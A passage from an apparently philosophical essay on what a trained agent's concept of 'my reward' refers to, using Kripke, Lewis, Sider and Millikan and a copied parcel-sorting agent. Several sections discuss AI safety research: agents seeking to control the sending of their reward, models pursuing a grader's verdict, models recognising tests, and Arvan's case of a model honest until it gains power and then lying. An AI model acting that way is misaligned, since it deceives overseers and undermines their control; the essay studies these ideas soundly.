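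A word can refer to a more natural candidate even when another candidate fits its use slightly better. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, imagines a community that can't tell gold from fool's gold and uses the word "gold" for both. Their word plausibly still means gold, especially if they rarely come across fool's gold, because gold is a much more natural kind than gold-or-fool's-gold.

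If the sorter has seen rewards go to other programs and has never treated them as its own, the content "reward in general" fits its behaviour less well. With λ at 0.5, the loss of fit has to be more than 1 point for the content "my own reward" to win. A sorter that has only ever dealt with one stream of reward has had no chance to ignore another, so its past gives an interpreter little reason to include "mine" in the content, and naturalness is a reason to leave it out.

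### Two registers that are exactly alike

If registers B and C are exactly alike, naturalness can't determine which one "my reward" refers to, because any definition available for one is available for the other.

Naturalness can, however, settle whether each copy's thoughts are about its own register or the other copy's, which symmetry left open. Williams points out that, for the word "I", the rule "whoever is speaking" is simpler than "the symmetrical counterpart of whoever is speaking", because the second contains the first. For the sorter, "x is the reward of y, and y contains this thought" has a length of 3. Making it about the other copy's reward adds another "and" and the term "is the counterpart of", for a total of 5.

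When two registers differ, naturalness may be a bad reason to choose between them. Suppose register B is a single memory cell and register C is spread over three disks. B is the more natural object, but it would be strange if the copy at C were thinking about B because B is tidier. The own content avoids this because it assigns each copy its register by a rule that is equally simple for both.

### Sider on personal identity

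Philosophers have long argued about whether a person goes where her body goes or where her memories and character go. Sider tentatively argues that no fact settles it. The copy question has the same structure. For a term to be indeterminate, Sider says, it must have several candidate meanings, none of which fits our use of the term better than the others or is more natural, and no further candidate can do better overall.

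Our use of "person" seems to favour neither candidate. After a death people say "Grandpa is gone", but also "There's Grandpa, there in the casket". Sider also uses a thought experiment by Bernard Williams (not the Williams of the permutation proof). An experimenter moves one person's memories into another person's body, then tortures the first person's original body. If this is described as an exchange of bodies, the first person seems lucky to have escaped. But if someone tells you that you will lose your memories, acquire false ones and then be tortured, you will still be afraid. Sider finds the two kinds of continuity about equally natural, and says that denying this would be like calling Victorian houses a more natural kind than Tudor ones.

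He also considers a third candidate, on which a person survives if either her body or her mind continues. The "either... or" makes it slightly less natural. It also fits our judgments less well, because whether we think of the person as following her memories into a new body or staying with her old one, we deny that she is in the other.

The own content follows the machine and the program content follows the software, much as one theory of persons follows the body and the other follows the mind. If Sider is right about houses and people, the difference between lengths of 3 and 5 may be too small to matter here, and "my reward" could be indeterminate between this machine's reward and the reward of every machine running the program.

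Sider's argument requires both candidates to exist, and this premise is easier to defend for the sorter than for people. For people, he thinks it depends on the metaphysics of persisting things. If two things can never be in the same place at the same time, and things have no temporal parts, the word "person" may have only one candidate meaning. For the sorter, anyone can check the premise by counting the registers in the depot.

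The premise about use is harder to establish. Sider counts our reactions to imaginary cases as part of our use of a word, so the sorter's use of its concept includes what it would do if it learned about the copying. It might consistently work for its own belt or treat all the copies' rewards alike. Either pattern would make one interpretation fit its use better than the others. If its choice changed with the wording of the question, as ours does in Bernard Williams's example, the case for indeterminacy would be much stronger. Sider warns that disagreement among philosophers doesn't establish that a question has no answer, because a new thought experiment might decide it. Engineers can actually carry out such an experiment on a program.

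### Numbers in place of registers

Williams's main objection in the 2007 paper is that naturalness might pick the wrong interpretation altogether. The logician Leon Henkin proved that any consistent set of sentences of a certain standard kind is true on some interpretation. That interpretation can be about any things we choose, including numbers, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose the sorter believes "a shows 1" and "b does not show 1". We can let "a" refer to the number 0, "b" refer to the number 1, and "shows 1" apply only to the number 0. Both beliefs are then true, but neither is about a register.

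This interpretation doesn't inherit the sensible one's complexity, because it isn't a scrambled version of it. If the sorter's beliefs can be true in a world with finitely many things, we can define each numerical predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The list will be long, but its length doesn't depend on what matter is made of. The sensible interpretation would be longer in a world with further particles beneath the quarks, because its definitions of "register" and "parcel" have to go all the way down to the most basic particles.

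Suppose the numerical interpretation takes a million connectives and the sensible one takes 900,000. If each extra layer of matter adds 50,000 to the sensible interpretation, then with three more layers the numerical one is simpler. The depot would look the same and the sorter would behave the same, but all its thoughts would be about numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He finds it incredible that hidden layers of matter could have this effect, and he adds that we don't know the interpretations' real lengths, so our own world might be Pythagorean.

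One reply is that some larger-scale properties are also basic. If biology and geology have their own basic properties, definitions needn't go down to the quarks, and further layers wouldn't make them longer. Williams's 2011 paper discusses this reply and two others. Another option is to treat "more natural than" as basic and stop measuring definitions. But we need to rank whole interpretations, and ranking single properties may not be enough. With three terms to interpret, interpretation A might do better than B on two terms, B better than C on two, and C better than A on two.

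We could also measure definitions in a familiar language such as English. Williams objects that French speakers might apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", and it would then be wrong to conclude that "vert" means green just because English has a word for green. An engineer interpreting a machine could make the same mistake. If she takes her basic vocabulary from a reinforcement learning textbook, which includes "reward", she will tend to find the textbook's concept of reward in the machine whether or not it is there.

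### Naturalness and reasonable belief

Some philosophers think that Lewis never held the theory that Williams attacks. In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz finds no evidence that he did, and argues that Lewis's account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In that account, sentences get their meanings from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe and expect of one another. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz. In his reply to them, *Lewis on magnetism*, he adds that the theory gives sensible results only for languages that can express a great deal, and only if we already know what the logical words mean. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to the sorter, which may have only a few concepts and perhaps nothing that works like "not" or "every". Schwarz grants that one footnote counts against his reading of Lewis. In it, Lewis writes that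 when we do nothing to favour a less eligible referent, "the more eligible wins by default".

Lewis's account of thought matters more for an agent without a public language. Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness enters that account through rationality. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. A good interpretation attributes reasonable beliefs where it can, so it attributes the belief that all emeralds are green. On this reading, "use plus naturalness" is a helpful rule of thumb that can fail in extreme cases.

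Weatherson uses this to answer Williams. In his example, O'Leary says the beer is in the fridge, and Daniels walks to the fridge. If the remark had been about a mathematical structure, Daniels would have had no reason to get up. Similarly, if the sorter is interpreted as thinking only about numbers, it has no reason to want a better camera. The reply depends on treating what agents do, as well as which sentences they accept, as evidence for an interpretation.

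Behaviour alone still isn't enough, because Lewis found a way to scramble beliefs and desires together. Let f exchange possible situations that are alike in the agent's evidence and behaviour. If C measures how strongly the agent believes something and V how much it wants it, the scrambled versions C′ and V′ satisfy

C′(f(S)) = C(S) and V′(f(S)) = V(S)

and they explain the agent's behaviour equally well. Suppose that the copy at register B can keep the fast camera or send it to the original's belt, and it keeps it. Perhaps it wants register B to rise, and gives this a probability of 0.9 if it keeps the camera and 0.1 if it sends it away. Or perhaps it wants register A to rise, and gives *that* a probability of 0.9 if it keeps the camera and 0.1 if it sends it away. If the desired result is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, keeping the camera is worth 0.9 and sending it away 0.1 on both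 interpretations.

What the copy knows can break this tie. If it knows that it is a copy and that its belt now feeds register B, it would be unreasonable for it to believe that keeping the camera will raise A, so the better interpretation is that it wants its own reward. But if nobody has told it about the copying, it is reasonable for it to believe that its work raises A, since that was true for as long as its records go back. Lewis's principle favours reasonable beliefs over true ones, so it doesn't matter that this belief is now false. The uninformed copy could be thinking about A and have a reasonable but false belief about its wiring, or be thinking about its own reward and have a true belief.

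The facts about the uninformed copy include what it would do if someone told it the truth. If it would keep working for its own belt, that supports the own content. If it would send the camera to the original, that supports register A. Højmark and colleagues face a similar tie between pursuing the grader's verdict and pursuing what the developers intend, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They also break the tie by changing what the model believes. A sceptic could say that the new information changes the copy's concept rather than revealing what it was about before. This is hard to rule out if the information comes through further training, but less plausible if the copy reads it once and its weights stay the same.

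### Concepts that many networks share

Naturalness may seem easier to study in machine learning than in metaphysics. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of summarising the world suit it better than others, so very different learners will tend to arrive at the same concepts. If so, we could train many networks separately and treat the concepts they share as the natural ones.

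Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to track the grader's preferences, because doing so earns high scores in many environments. This gives some reason to expect capable models to share a concept of the grader, but that concept needn't match the researchers'. The researchers use "grader" for a reward model during training, an evaluation during testing and a monitor after release. A network might treat these three as separate, or it might group them all with the developers as whoever is checking its work.

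Even if the networks did agree, that wouldn't make the concept natural in Lewis's sense. For Lewis, naturalness belongs to the things we refer to, regardless of who is thinking about them. Networks might agree because they all learned from human writing and so share our way of dividing up the world, whether or not it is a natural one. They might also agree because similar training rewarded the same shortcut.

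Agreement between networks is more relevant on Weatherson's reading, where a property is natural if a reasonable thinker can generalise about it from little evidence. Weatherson allows that naturalness in this sense might depend on how people actually generalise. If it does, it could also depend on which properties other learners generalise about easily.

That might help with the level question, by showing whether learners usually settle on the verdict, the number or success at the task. It can't help with the copy question, because two copies of the sorter have exactly the same concepts even though one is connected to register B and the other to register C.

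## Kripke's sceptical argument: is there any fact to find?

The theories so far disagree about which facts determine what "my reward" refers to, but they all assume that some facts do. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, that no facts determine what this or any other concept refers to. He didn't endorse the argument and called its conclusion "insane and intolerable", but he considered about ten facts that might refute it and argued, on behalf of an imaginary sceptic, that none of them does.

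### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, the answer that agrees with your past meaning is 5. You have probably added numbers larger than 57, but some numbers are larger than any you have added, and the sceptic can make the change there instead.

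The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect. He asks which fact about you made "plus" stand for addition rather than quaddition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, this fact has to make it true that you meant addition and show why you ought to answer 125. You may cite anything, including private experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic gives you access to every relevant fact about your mind and behaviour. If you still can't produce a fact that settles the question, he concludes that there isn't one. He starts with what you meant in the past because he needs meaningful words to ask his question, but if nothing settled what you meant then, nothing settles what you mean now.

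Philosophers disagree about the "ought", and some think that meaning something creates a real obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* report that in a 2021 seminar Kripke said he had meant only a conditional obligation, that *if* you want to keep to your earlier meaning, you ought to answer 125. The first requirement alone causes trouble for a reward concept, because a belief about reward needs conditions under which it is true.

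Paul Boghossian points out that Kripke's argument relies only on what it is to have content, not on what kind of thing has it. It therefore applies to a parcel sorter's internal states as much as to the word "plus".

### The bent reward rule

Suppose it is Thursday, and on Friday the technician will install a copy beside the original. Consider two rules for "my reward":

Straight rule: it refers to the reward of the program in which the thought occurs.

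Under the bent rule, "my reward" refers to that same reward until the first copy exists, and afterwards to the total reward of the original and all the copies.

For the original, the straight rule gives the reward at register A throughout. The bent rule gives the reward at A until Friday and the sum of the rewards at A and B after that. If both registers show 1 on Friday evening, the original's belief "my reward for the last parcel was 1" is true under the straight rule and false under the bent one, which gives 2. If A shows 0 and B shows 1, the same belief is false under the straight rule and true under the bent one.

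The sceptic's question is which fact about the sorter on Thursday excludes the bent rule.

The sorter's past use of "my reward" doesn't settle which rule it follows. It has received a million rewards, and the two rules agree about all of them. Training can't have favoured either rule, because the error that corrects the value estimate depends on the reward that arrived, and that was the same number under both. Sider quotes Kripke's statement of the difficulty in a teaching handout, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". Kripke's own theory of names doesn't help, because the concept's history leads back to register A whichever rule the sorter follows.

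The sceptic can challenge a method as well as a set of examples. Suppose you learned addition by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting for small heaps and differs for large ones. Similarly, if the sorter's records contain the sentence "my reward is the reward of this program", the sceptic can read "this program" as the one running copy until Friday and all the copies afterwards. A note defining "this program" would contain more expressions to interpret.

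Feelings and mental images have the same weakness. An internal state that activates whenever a reward arrives has only activated when there was one stream of reward, so it fits both rules.

### What the sorter would do on Friday

On Thursday the sorter also has dispositions, which are facts about what it would do in situations it hasn't met, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Engineers could put the sorter in a simulated depot with one copy and offer it a fast camera. Keeping the camera would add 1 to the sorter's own reward, and giving it away would add 3 to the copy's. If the sorter understands the choice and aims to increase its reward, it should keep the camera under the straight rule and give it away under the bent one.

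The sceptic can change the point at which the two interpretations diverge. In the arithmetical case, he redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for you to have any disposition to add. For the sorter, he can propose an interpretation that no trial could test, in which "my reward" refers to the program's own reward until there are more copies than the matter in the universe could run, and to the copies' total reward after that.

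Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass will get there intact. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she has the potential to become world champion now.

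However, this difference between the two rules hardly matters for the copy question. The rules agree for any number of copies that a real depot could run, so each real copy's thoughts would still be about a definite reward.

Mistakes cause more trouble for the idea that what someone means is whatever he is disposed to answer. Kripke's sceptic imagines people who are consistently disposed to get sums wrong. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. On this view, he means a function for which 28 is correct, so he has made no mistake. Suppose the sorter keeps the camera in 970 of 1,000 trials and gives it away in 30. On the simplest dispositional theory, those 30 gifts are part of what it means by "my reward", so they can't be errors. If we call them errors, we need a reason for not calling the other 970 errors instead.

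Jared Warren proposed a more careful version in 2020. On his account, Jones means addition if Jones is stably disposed, in normal situations, to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. Normal situations exclude drunkenness, exhaustion and mind-altering drugs. "Stably" means that, as the number of questions grows, the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero. If all 30 of the sorter's gifts happened while its server was overheating, and it always keeps the camera when the server is cool, Warren's theory favours the straight rule over the bent one.

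In their encyclopedia entry, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object that Jones's disposition is also consistent with meaning some other function and getting it wrong every time. Likewise, the sorter could mean the total and make the same mistake in every trial. They doubt that any description of normal situations could exclude all such possibilities without mentioning what Jones means. A defender of Warren can reply that he doesn't have to exclude them by logic, since he claims that meaning addition consists in having the disposition. Miller and Sultanescu answer that he still needs grounds for choosing which situations count as normal. Engineers can at least identify an overheating server without mentioning what "my reward" means, so Warren has a non-circular description of normal situations in the sorter's case. But he hasn't explained why what the sorter does on a cool server should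 determine what it means.

Even on a cool server, a camera trial tests the sorter's beliefs as well as its concept. A sorter that means the total might keep the camera because it wrongly thinks the copy has been switched off. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections apply only to theories that match each expression with one disposition, and that a theory using all of a speaker's dispositions together can survive them. Under such a theory, a second trial could help, in which the sorter first reports whether it thinks the copy is running.

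### Do the weights settle it?

Engineers have a complete list of a network's weights, whereas nobody can work out all of a person's dispositions by examining her brain. Given the weights, arithmetic determines the output for every input, including those nobody will ever try. The sorter therefore seems to have what Kripke's sceptic says a person lacks, a finite thing that determines an answer for every case.

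Several readers made a similar objection in the comments on *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012), a blog post about Kripke's argument. One of them, a former programmer, wrote that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could work out from its logic gates whether it was an adding or a quadding machine. A computer scientist had already pointed out there that all practical machines quadd, because they run out of bits. When a machine adds 1 to a 32-bit register that holds 4,294,967,295, the register goes to 0. The machine could be adding and failing at the limit, or correctly performing an operation in which the numbers go round like the hours on a clock. Even a single gate allows two readings. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0.

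Even if we set these problems aside and grant that the weights determine every output, they don't determine what an output is about. After the copying, each belt earns an average of 0.95 per parcel, and the original estimates its reward for the next parcel at 0.95. This is accurate as an estimate of its own reward but too low as an estimate of the total, which averages 1.9. An engineer can derive 0.95 from the weights, but she can't tell whether the estimate is correct unless she already knows which of these two quantities it is supposed to estimate.

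Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find a related difficulty in detecting a system's goals, whether from its behaviour or its internal states. A goal made up of conditions p1 to pn is hard to distinguish from one that adds another condition. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse in a maze may want this particular piece of cheese, or any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong for some of their examples, since we can replace the cheese and see whether the mouse still runs for it, just as a technician can replace a register. But each experiment tests only the extra conditions that someone has thought of.

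### What counts as a malfunction

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote in the book and at greater length in lectures in 1984. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) works from a transcript of one of these lectures, in which Kripke speaks for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Kripke argued against the idea that having a mind consists in running a certain program.

A program is an abstract object, unlike the physical machine that runs it. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length by working through the digits and carrying, but it can't multiply numbers of any length. Real machines also overheat, jam and eventually stop, so imagining unlimited memory doesn't remove every limit. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and 0 otherwise. Nothing a real machine ever does will show that it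 is multiplying rather than nultiplying.

Kripke argues that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running, so malfunctioning isn't a physical property. He uses this against the natural reply that the machine would give the product if nothing went wrong. "This machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete, like "this town is north". We have to say "malfunctioning as a multiplier" or "malfunctioning as a nultiplier", and the laws of physics don't determine which.

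The argument carries over to the depot. Suppose starting the first copy heats the server, a memory cell flips, and the original's estimate jumps from 0.95 to 1.9. The technician says that the heat damaged the memory. But if the program follows the bent rule, the machine has done what it should, since 1.9 is the average total, and a server that stayed cool and kept estimating 0.95 would be the faulty one. If we say that the original would have kept estimating 0.95 had nothing gone wrong, we are assuming that it follows the straight rule.

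Jeff Buechner extended the argument from minds to ordinary computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018). Each step of a calculation could be normal operation in computing one function or a breakdown in computing another. N steps can therefore be classified in 2^N ways, which is 1,024 for ten steps.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) argues that the usual definition of when a machine computes a function needs only a small, natural addition to avoid Kripke's criticisms. One could try defining normal operation by temperature and voltage. A sceptic will object that a manufacturer chooses the permitted temperatures because the chip does what its designers want within them. But a physicist who knew nothing about the designers might pick out nearly the same range, because the chip behaves regularly inside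 it and erratically outside. The sceptic can still define a program on which the erratic behaviour is correct, but the physicist's range gives us a reason, independent of what "my reward" means, to treat the flipped cell as a fault.

In practice we ask a machine's designers which function it computes. Burgess notes that we overlook the problem because the machines we deal with were made by people who had definite intentions about what they should compute. Buechner says that users can stipulate which function a computer computes, but he leaves open which users have this right and how competent they have to be. Asking the designers works better for the parcel sorter's register-reading code, since an engineer wrote it and can say what it is meant to do, than for its reward concept, which developed in training. The owner may never have had any intention about what that concept should refer to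 once there were two programs.

### Function and explanation

Ruth Millikan answered Kripke in 1990 with the example of hoverflies. To intercept a passing female, a male turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Perhaps no male ancestor met an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Past behaviour would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the actual rule except that the fly makes no turn at those speeds. Millikan replied that conforming to the quoverfly rule doesn't explain how the ancestors caught females, so the mechanism's function isn't to follow it.

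Similarly, the sorter's concept persisted because its predictions matched the reward that the program's own actions produced. The clause about what happens once a copy exists played no part in this, so Millikan's answer supports the straight rule.

Feser, summarising Buechner's earlier exposition of Kripke, gives the sceptic's reply. For any program natural selection may have given us, another has equal survival value, and the biological facts don't favour either. Millikan can grant that the two are equally useful and still deny that they explain the past equally well. The sceptic will then ask why the straight rule is the better explanation. If it is better because it is simpler or more general, Millikan's theory needs something like naturalness as well as history.

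More fundamentally, Burgess thinks that after Darwin we can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that this is what it is *for*. Feser agrees that a materialist can't account for real purposes, but concludes that we should return to Aristotle and accept that nature contains them. Millikan tries to derive purposes from a history of copying and selection, and if she can't, her answer to Kripke fails too.

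### A bend that disappears

In 1983, David Lewis defended the naive solution to the puzzle, which is that meaning addition is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. He held that cases of adding really are more alike than cases of quadding. Neither is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or". Addition is therefore easier to mean, and we should attribute quaddition only if something in the thinker favours it.

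This works against many bent rules. The rule "my own reward until the thousandth copy exists, and the total afterwards" needs two clauses and a number, and nothing in the sorter corresponds to the number. But we can state the original bent rule without a bend. While there is only one program, the total reward of all copies is that program's reward, so the rule "the total reward of all the copies" gives the same answers as the bent rule, both before Friday and after, without an "until" or an "or". Unlike quaddition, this rule isn't strange, since a company that wanted its sorters to cooperate might choose it.

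Lewis's answer to Kripke may therefore succeed in general and still leave the copy question open. Naturalness excludes the switch at the thousandth copy, but we still have to compare the straight rule with the total directly, and the result can depend on the vocabulary we use to measure definitions. James Shaw's recent variant, which replaces Lewis's metaphysics with ordinary ideas of regularity, has the same limitation. On his view, we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from the clear cases. But "my own reward" and "the reward of all the copies" are both regular ways to continue from a time when there was only one agent.

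Lewis's answer to Kripke also faces objections. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke had already complained that nobody had worked out how to measure simplicity, and that a human measure of it would itself need interpreting. Lewis's naturalness avoids the second complaint because it doesn't depend on people. Burgess compares it to the planes along which a crystal splits, where our clumsy taps can produce a clean division that we couldn't have traced ourselves, but he is incredulous about the idea.

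Critics also object that we know what we mean by "plus" without working out which meaning is most natural. This objection matters less for the sorter, since we needn't assume it knows what its concept refers to.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Boghossian suggests instead that if no other facts determine what we mean, meaning may not consist in other facts. He is sympathetic to the view that facts about mental content are basic, though he finds this implausible for the meanings of words. Kripke considered the idea that meaning is basic and called it "desperate". He found it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that already covers infinitely many sums, and how we could know about that state directly. Boghossian replies that Kripke needed to show that something is wrong with such states, but only expressed puzzlement.

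In 2015 Boghossian argued that if meaning is determinate, fixing all the non-semantic facts wouldn't fix it. If that holds for the sorter, two depots could be alike in every weight, wire and past reward, while "my reward" followed the straight rule in one and the bent rule in the other. There would be a fact to find, but examining the machines couldn't reveal it. Other philosophers who treat meaning as irreducible, such as William Child, don't accept this independence. Child distinguishes the claim that we can't explain meaning in more basic terms from the claim that it could vary while everything else stayed the same. His view allows weights and wiring to be good evidence about reference, though it gives no procedure for working out the reference from them.

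### A community of copies

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein solves the problem by giving up the search for a fact about the individual. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. The practice is useful because it helps us judge whom we can deal with. To buy five apples, for example, we need a grocer who goes on counting as we do.

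A set of copies would be a peculiar community, because two sorters with the same weights will give the same answer to the same question, so their agreement is no evidence that either is following the rule correctly. Wittgenstein joked about a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Comparing the copies' answers can expose a fault that affects only one of them, such as an overheated memory cell, but not a mistaken rule that they all inherited. If every copy started reporting the total on Friday, they would all still agree. Copies that trained separately for a year could begin to check one another, but instances that share weights would go on changing together.

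The depot's staff might be a better community. They have never dealt with a copied sorter, but they know how "my" works for colleagues with separate salaries. If an English-speaking sorter called everyone's reward "my reward", they would correct it. This supports the straight rule for the English phrase. The support is much weaker for an internal reward concept, which nobody can hear or correct in the same way.

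There may also be no agreement about which community matters. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, argue that whether someone is following a rule depends on continued engagement with a language community, and that for ethical rules there may be no widely accepted community to consult. For "my reward", the candidate communities include the staff, reinforcement learning researchers and the other copies. If the researchers use "reward" for the number that updates the weights and the staff use it for good sorting, the choice of community also affects how we answer the level question.

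Miller and Sultanescu doubt that the community solution can stand on its own. If claims about meaning don't state facts, they must have some other use, and there must be a difference between using them correctly and incorrectly. The sceptic can reinterpret that difference too. In their example, when Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", we normally take the remark to be correct if he plans to write a fugue. The sceptic suggests that this holds only until a certain time, after which the remark is correct if he plans to write a novel. Explaining what rules this out is the original problem again.

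### Missing facts and missing evidence

An agent can also be unable to find out what its reward stands for when there is a fact about it. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for a formal, idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. The agent can't separate the message, which is the reward, from whatever the message is about. Take two hypotheses that the sorter might form about what earns reward: correct sorting, and the sending of a 1. Its observations change the odds between them like this:

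new odds = old odds × P(observations | sending) / P(observations | sorting)

When the scanner works properly, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If a torn label causes a correctly sorted parcel to get a 0, that can count against the sorting hypothesis but not against the other, because no 1 was sent.

The agent may therefore try to control the sending of its reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent this, including agents that imitate people and agents that care only about the near future, and have concerns about all of them. But the reward can still have an intended referent. The owner knows that she wanted parcels in the right chutes, even though the agent can't learn this from its rewards. Kripke's sceptic would ask what made her thought about parcels and not about quarcels, even if the agent could read her mind.

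Evidence about wiring is easier to get. A copy could missort a parcel on purpose and see which register drops to 0. That would show which register records its own results, but not that its concept of "my reward" refers to that register.

### Arvan's argument about alignment

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses a similar thought about rules to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that human values reliably guide its behaviour. He summarises his proof in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American. He argues that a language model can meet an unlimited range of situations, so there are in effect infinitely many functions it could have learned. To know that it is aligned, in his view, researchers would have to know how it will behave across that whole range. But all their evidence, from behavioural tests or from studying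 the model's internals, covers a tiny part of the range, and infinitely many misaligned functions fit any such evidence as well as the aligned ones do.

Arvan's example compares two functions a model might have learned. Under the first, it is always honest with people. Under the second, it is honest only until it acquires power over them, at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lies from then on. The date has passed, but any later one would do. He adds that no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over people, since no model has had it. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, Arvan assumes that the model has learned one function or the other. He claims that we can't find out which until it is too late.

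As stated, the argument would also prevent us from knowing what other people mean. Everything a friend has said fits the hypothesis that by "honest" she means honest until next January. But we do know what our friends mean, so two hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well without being equally believable. If an engineer initially thinks a model is 99 times as likely to have the plain rule as a particular dated one, a million truthful answers leave the odds at 99 to 1. Arvan proposes treating AI as we treat people, with policing and incentives, but this also relies on predicting that offenders will keep responding to punishment as they have before.

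Arvan's argument also treats internal evidence as just a larger set of tests. Engineers who found that a network had no way to represent the date could eliminate every rule that depends on the date. Arvan could switch to a rule that depends on signs of having power, and the engineers would then have to check whether the network can represent those signs.

A narrower worry remains, which is that a trained model may share too little with us for us to assume it will go on as we do. We assume this of other people partly because they have similar brains and upbringings. Arvan also points out that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, which is a specific reason to doubt test results. If similarity supports such predictions, one copy of the sorter has unusually good grounds for predicting another, since they share all their weights.

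### Teaching the new case

Wittgenstein's remarks also support a more hopeful approach. Instructions to people, like instructions to machines, never fully determine how they will be applied. People still mostly follow them as intended, because they have had similar training, belong to the same groups and have seen how others apply the same words. Someone who wants a machine to follow instructions as we do should therefore focus less on finding the right formula or inner state, and more on giving it varied examples of use and correcting what it does.

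In his lectures on mathematics, Wittgenstein imagined training someone to follow a rule for the steps below 100 and not caring what he does after that. This would be a different mathematics from ours, but there would be nothing wrong with it. The sorter's position on Thursday may be similar. Its training covered a depot with one program, and nobody has yet cared how its concept should apply to a depot with two.

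If so, the owner could train the sorter before Friday in simulated depots with two, five and fifty copies, choosing whether to reward it for predictions about its own belt or about the total. The straight rule and the bent rule would then produce different errors, and training would favour one of them. Kripke's sceptic could still propose a rule that bends at the fifty-first copy, but he would find it harder to raise the same doubt about the copies she plans to run.

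## What measurements of trained models show

Researchers have studied language models already trained with reinforcement learning by looking inside them for states that predict reward, changing the models' beliefs about what graders want, and having copies of one model play games against each other. None of these researchers set out to answer the copy question, but some of their results bear on it, and others bear on the level question.

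### Neurons that predict a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something like a value estimate inside several language models. As a model reads or writes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, and they call each position in that list a neuron. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes one layer's list as input and predicts whether the model's final answer will be correct. They trained it the way a value estimate is trained, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

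They then removed neurons from the probe's inputs, starting with those it relied on least. Its predictions stayed about as good with fewer than 1% of the neurons left. The predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written any of its answer. By the end of an answer, the probe's accuracy at ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one was usually above 80%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model itself uses these "value neurons" by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, normally solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random or by Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network.

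| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut the model's score on easier maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%. But it barely affected two tests of factual recall, where one score rose from 42.6% to 46.2% and the other fell from 27.2% to 24.2%.

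These results don't show that the neurons are about reward. In these experiments "reward" means that the final answer is correct, and a state can predict correct answers without being about reward. If problems with many conditions are hard, a neuron that responds to the number of conditions will help to predict failure. In the parcel sorter, a neuron that responds to blurred photographs would predict 0s in register A, although it might only be about the photograph.

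The zeroing experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to solve problems, but not that they estimate its chance of success. If they held only that estimate, losing them might make the model overconfident or too quick to give up, but it is hard to see why the score would fall from 75% to 1%. They probably also carry information that the calculation itself needs. The factual recall results count against the idea that zeroing simply breaks the model, but those questions usually need only short answers, and small errors can build up in a long solution.

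Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and mention two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with those whose values are unusually large, and zeroing a very large value could do a lot of damage whatever it represented.

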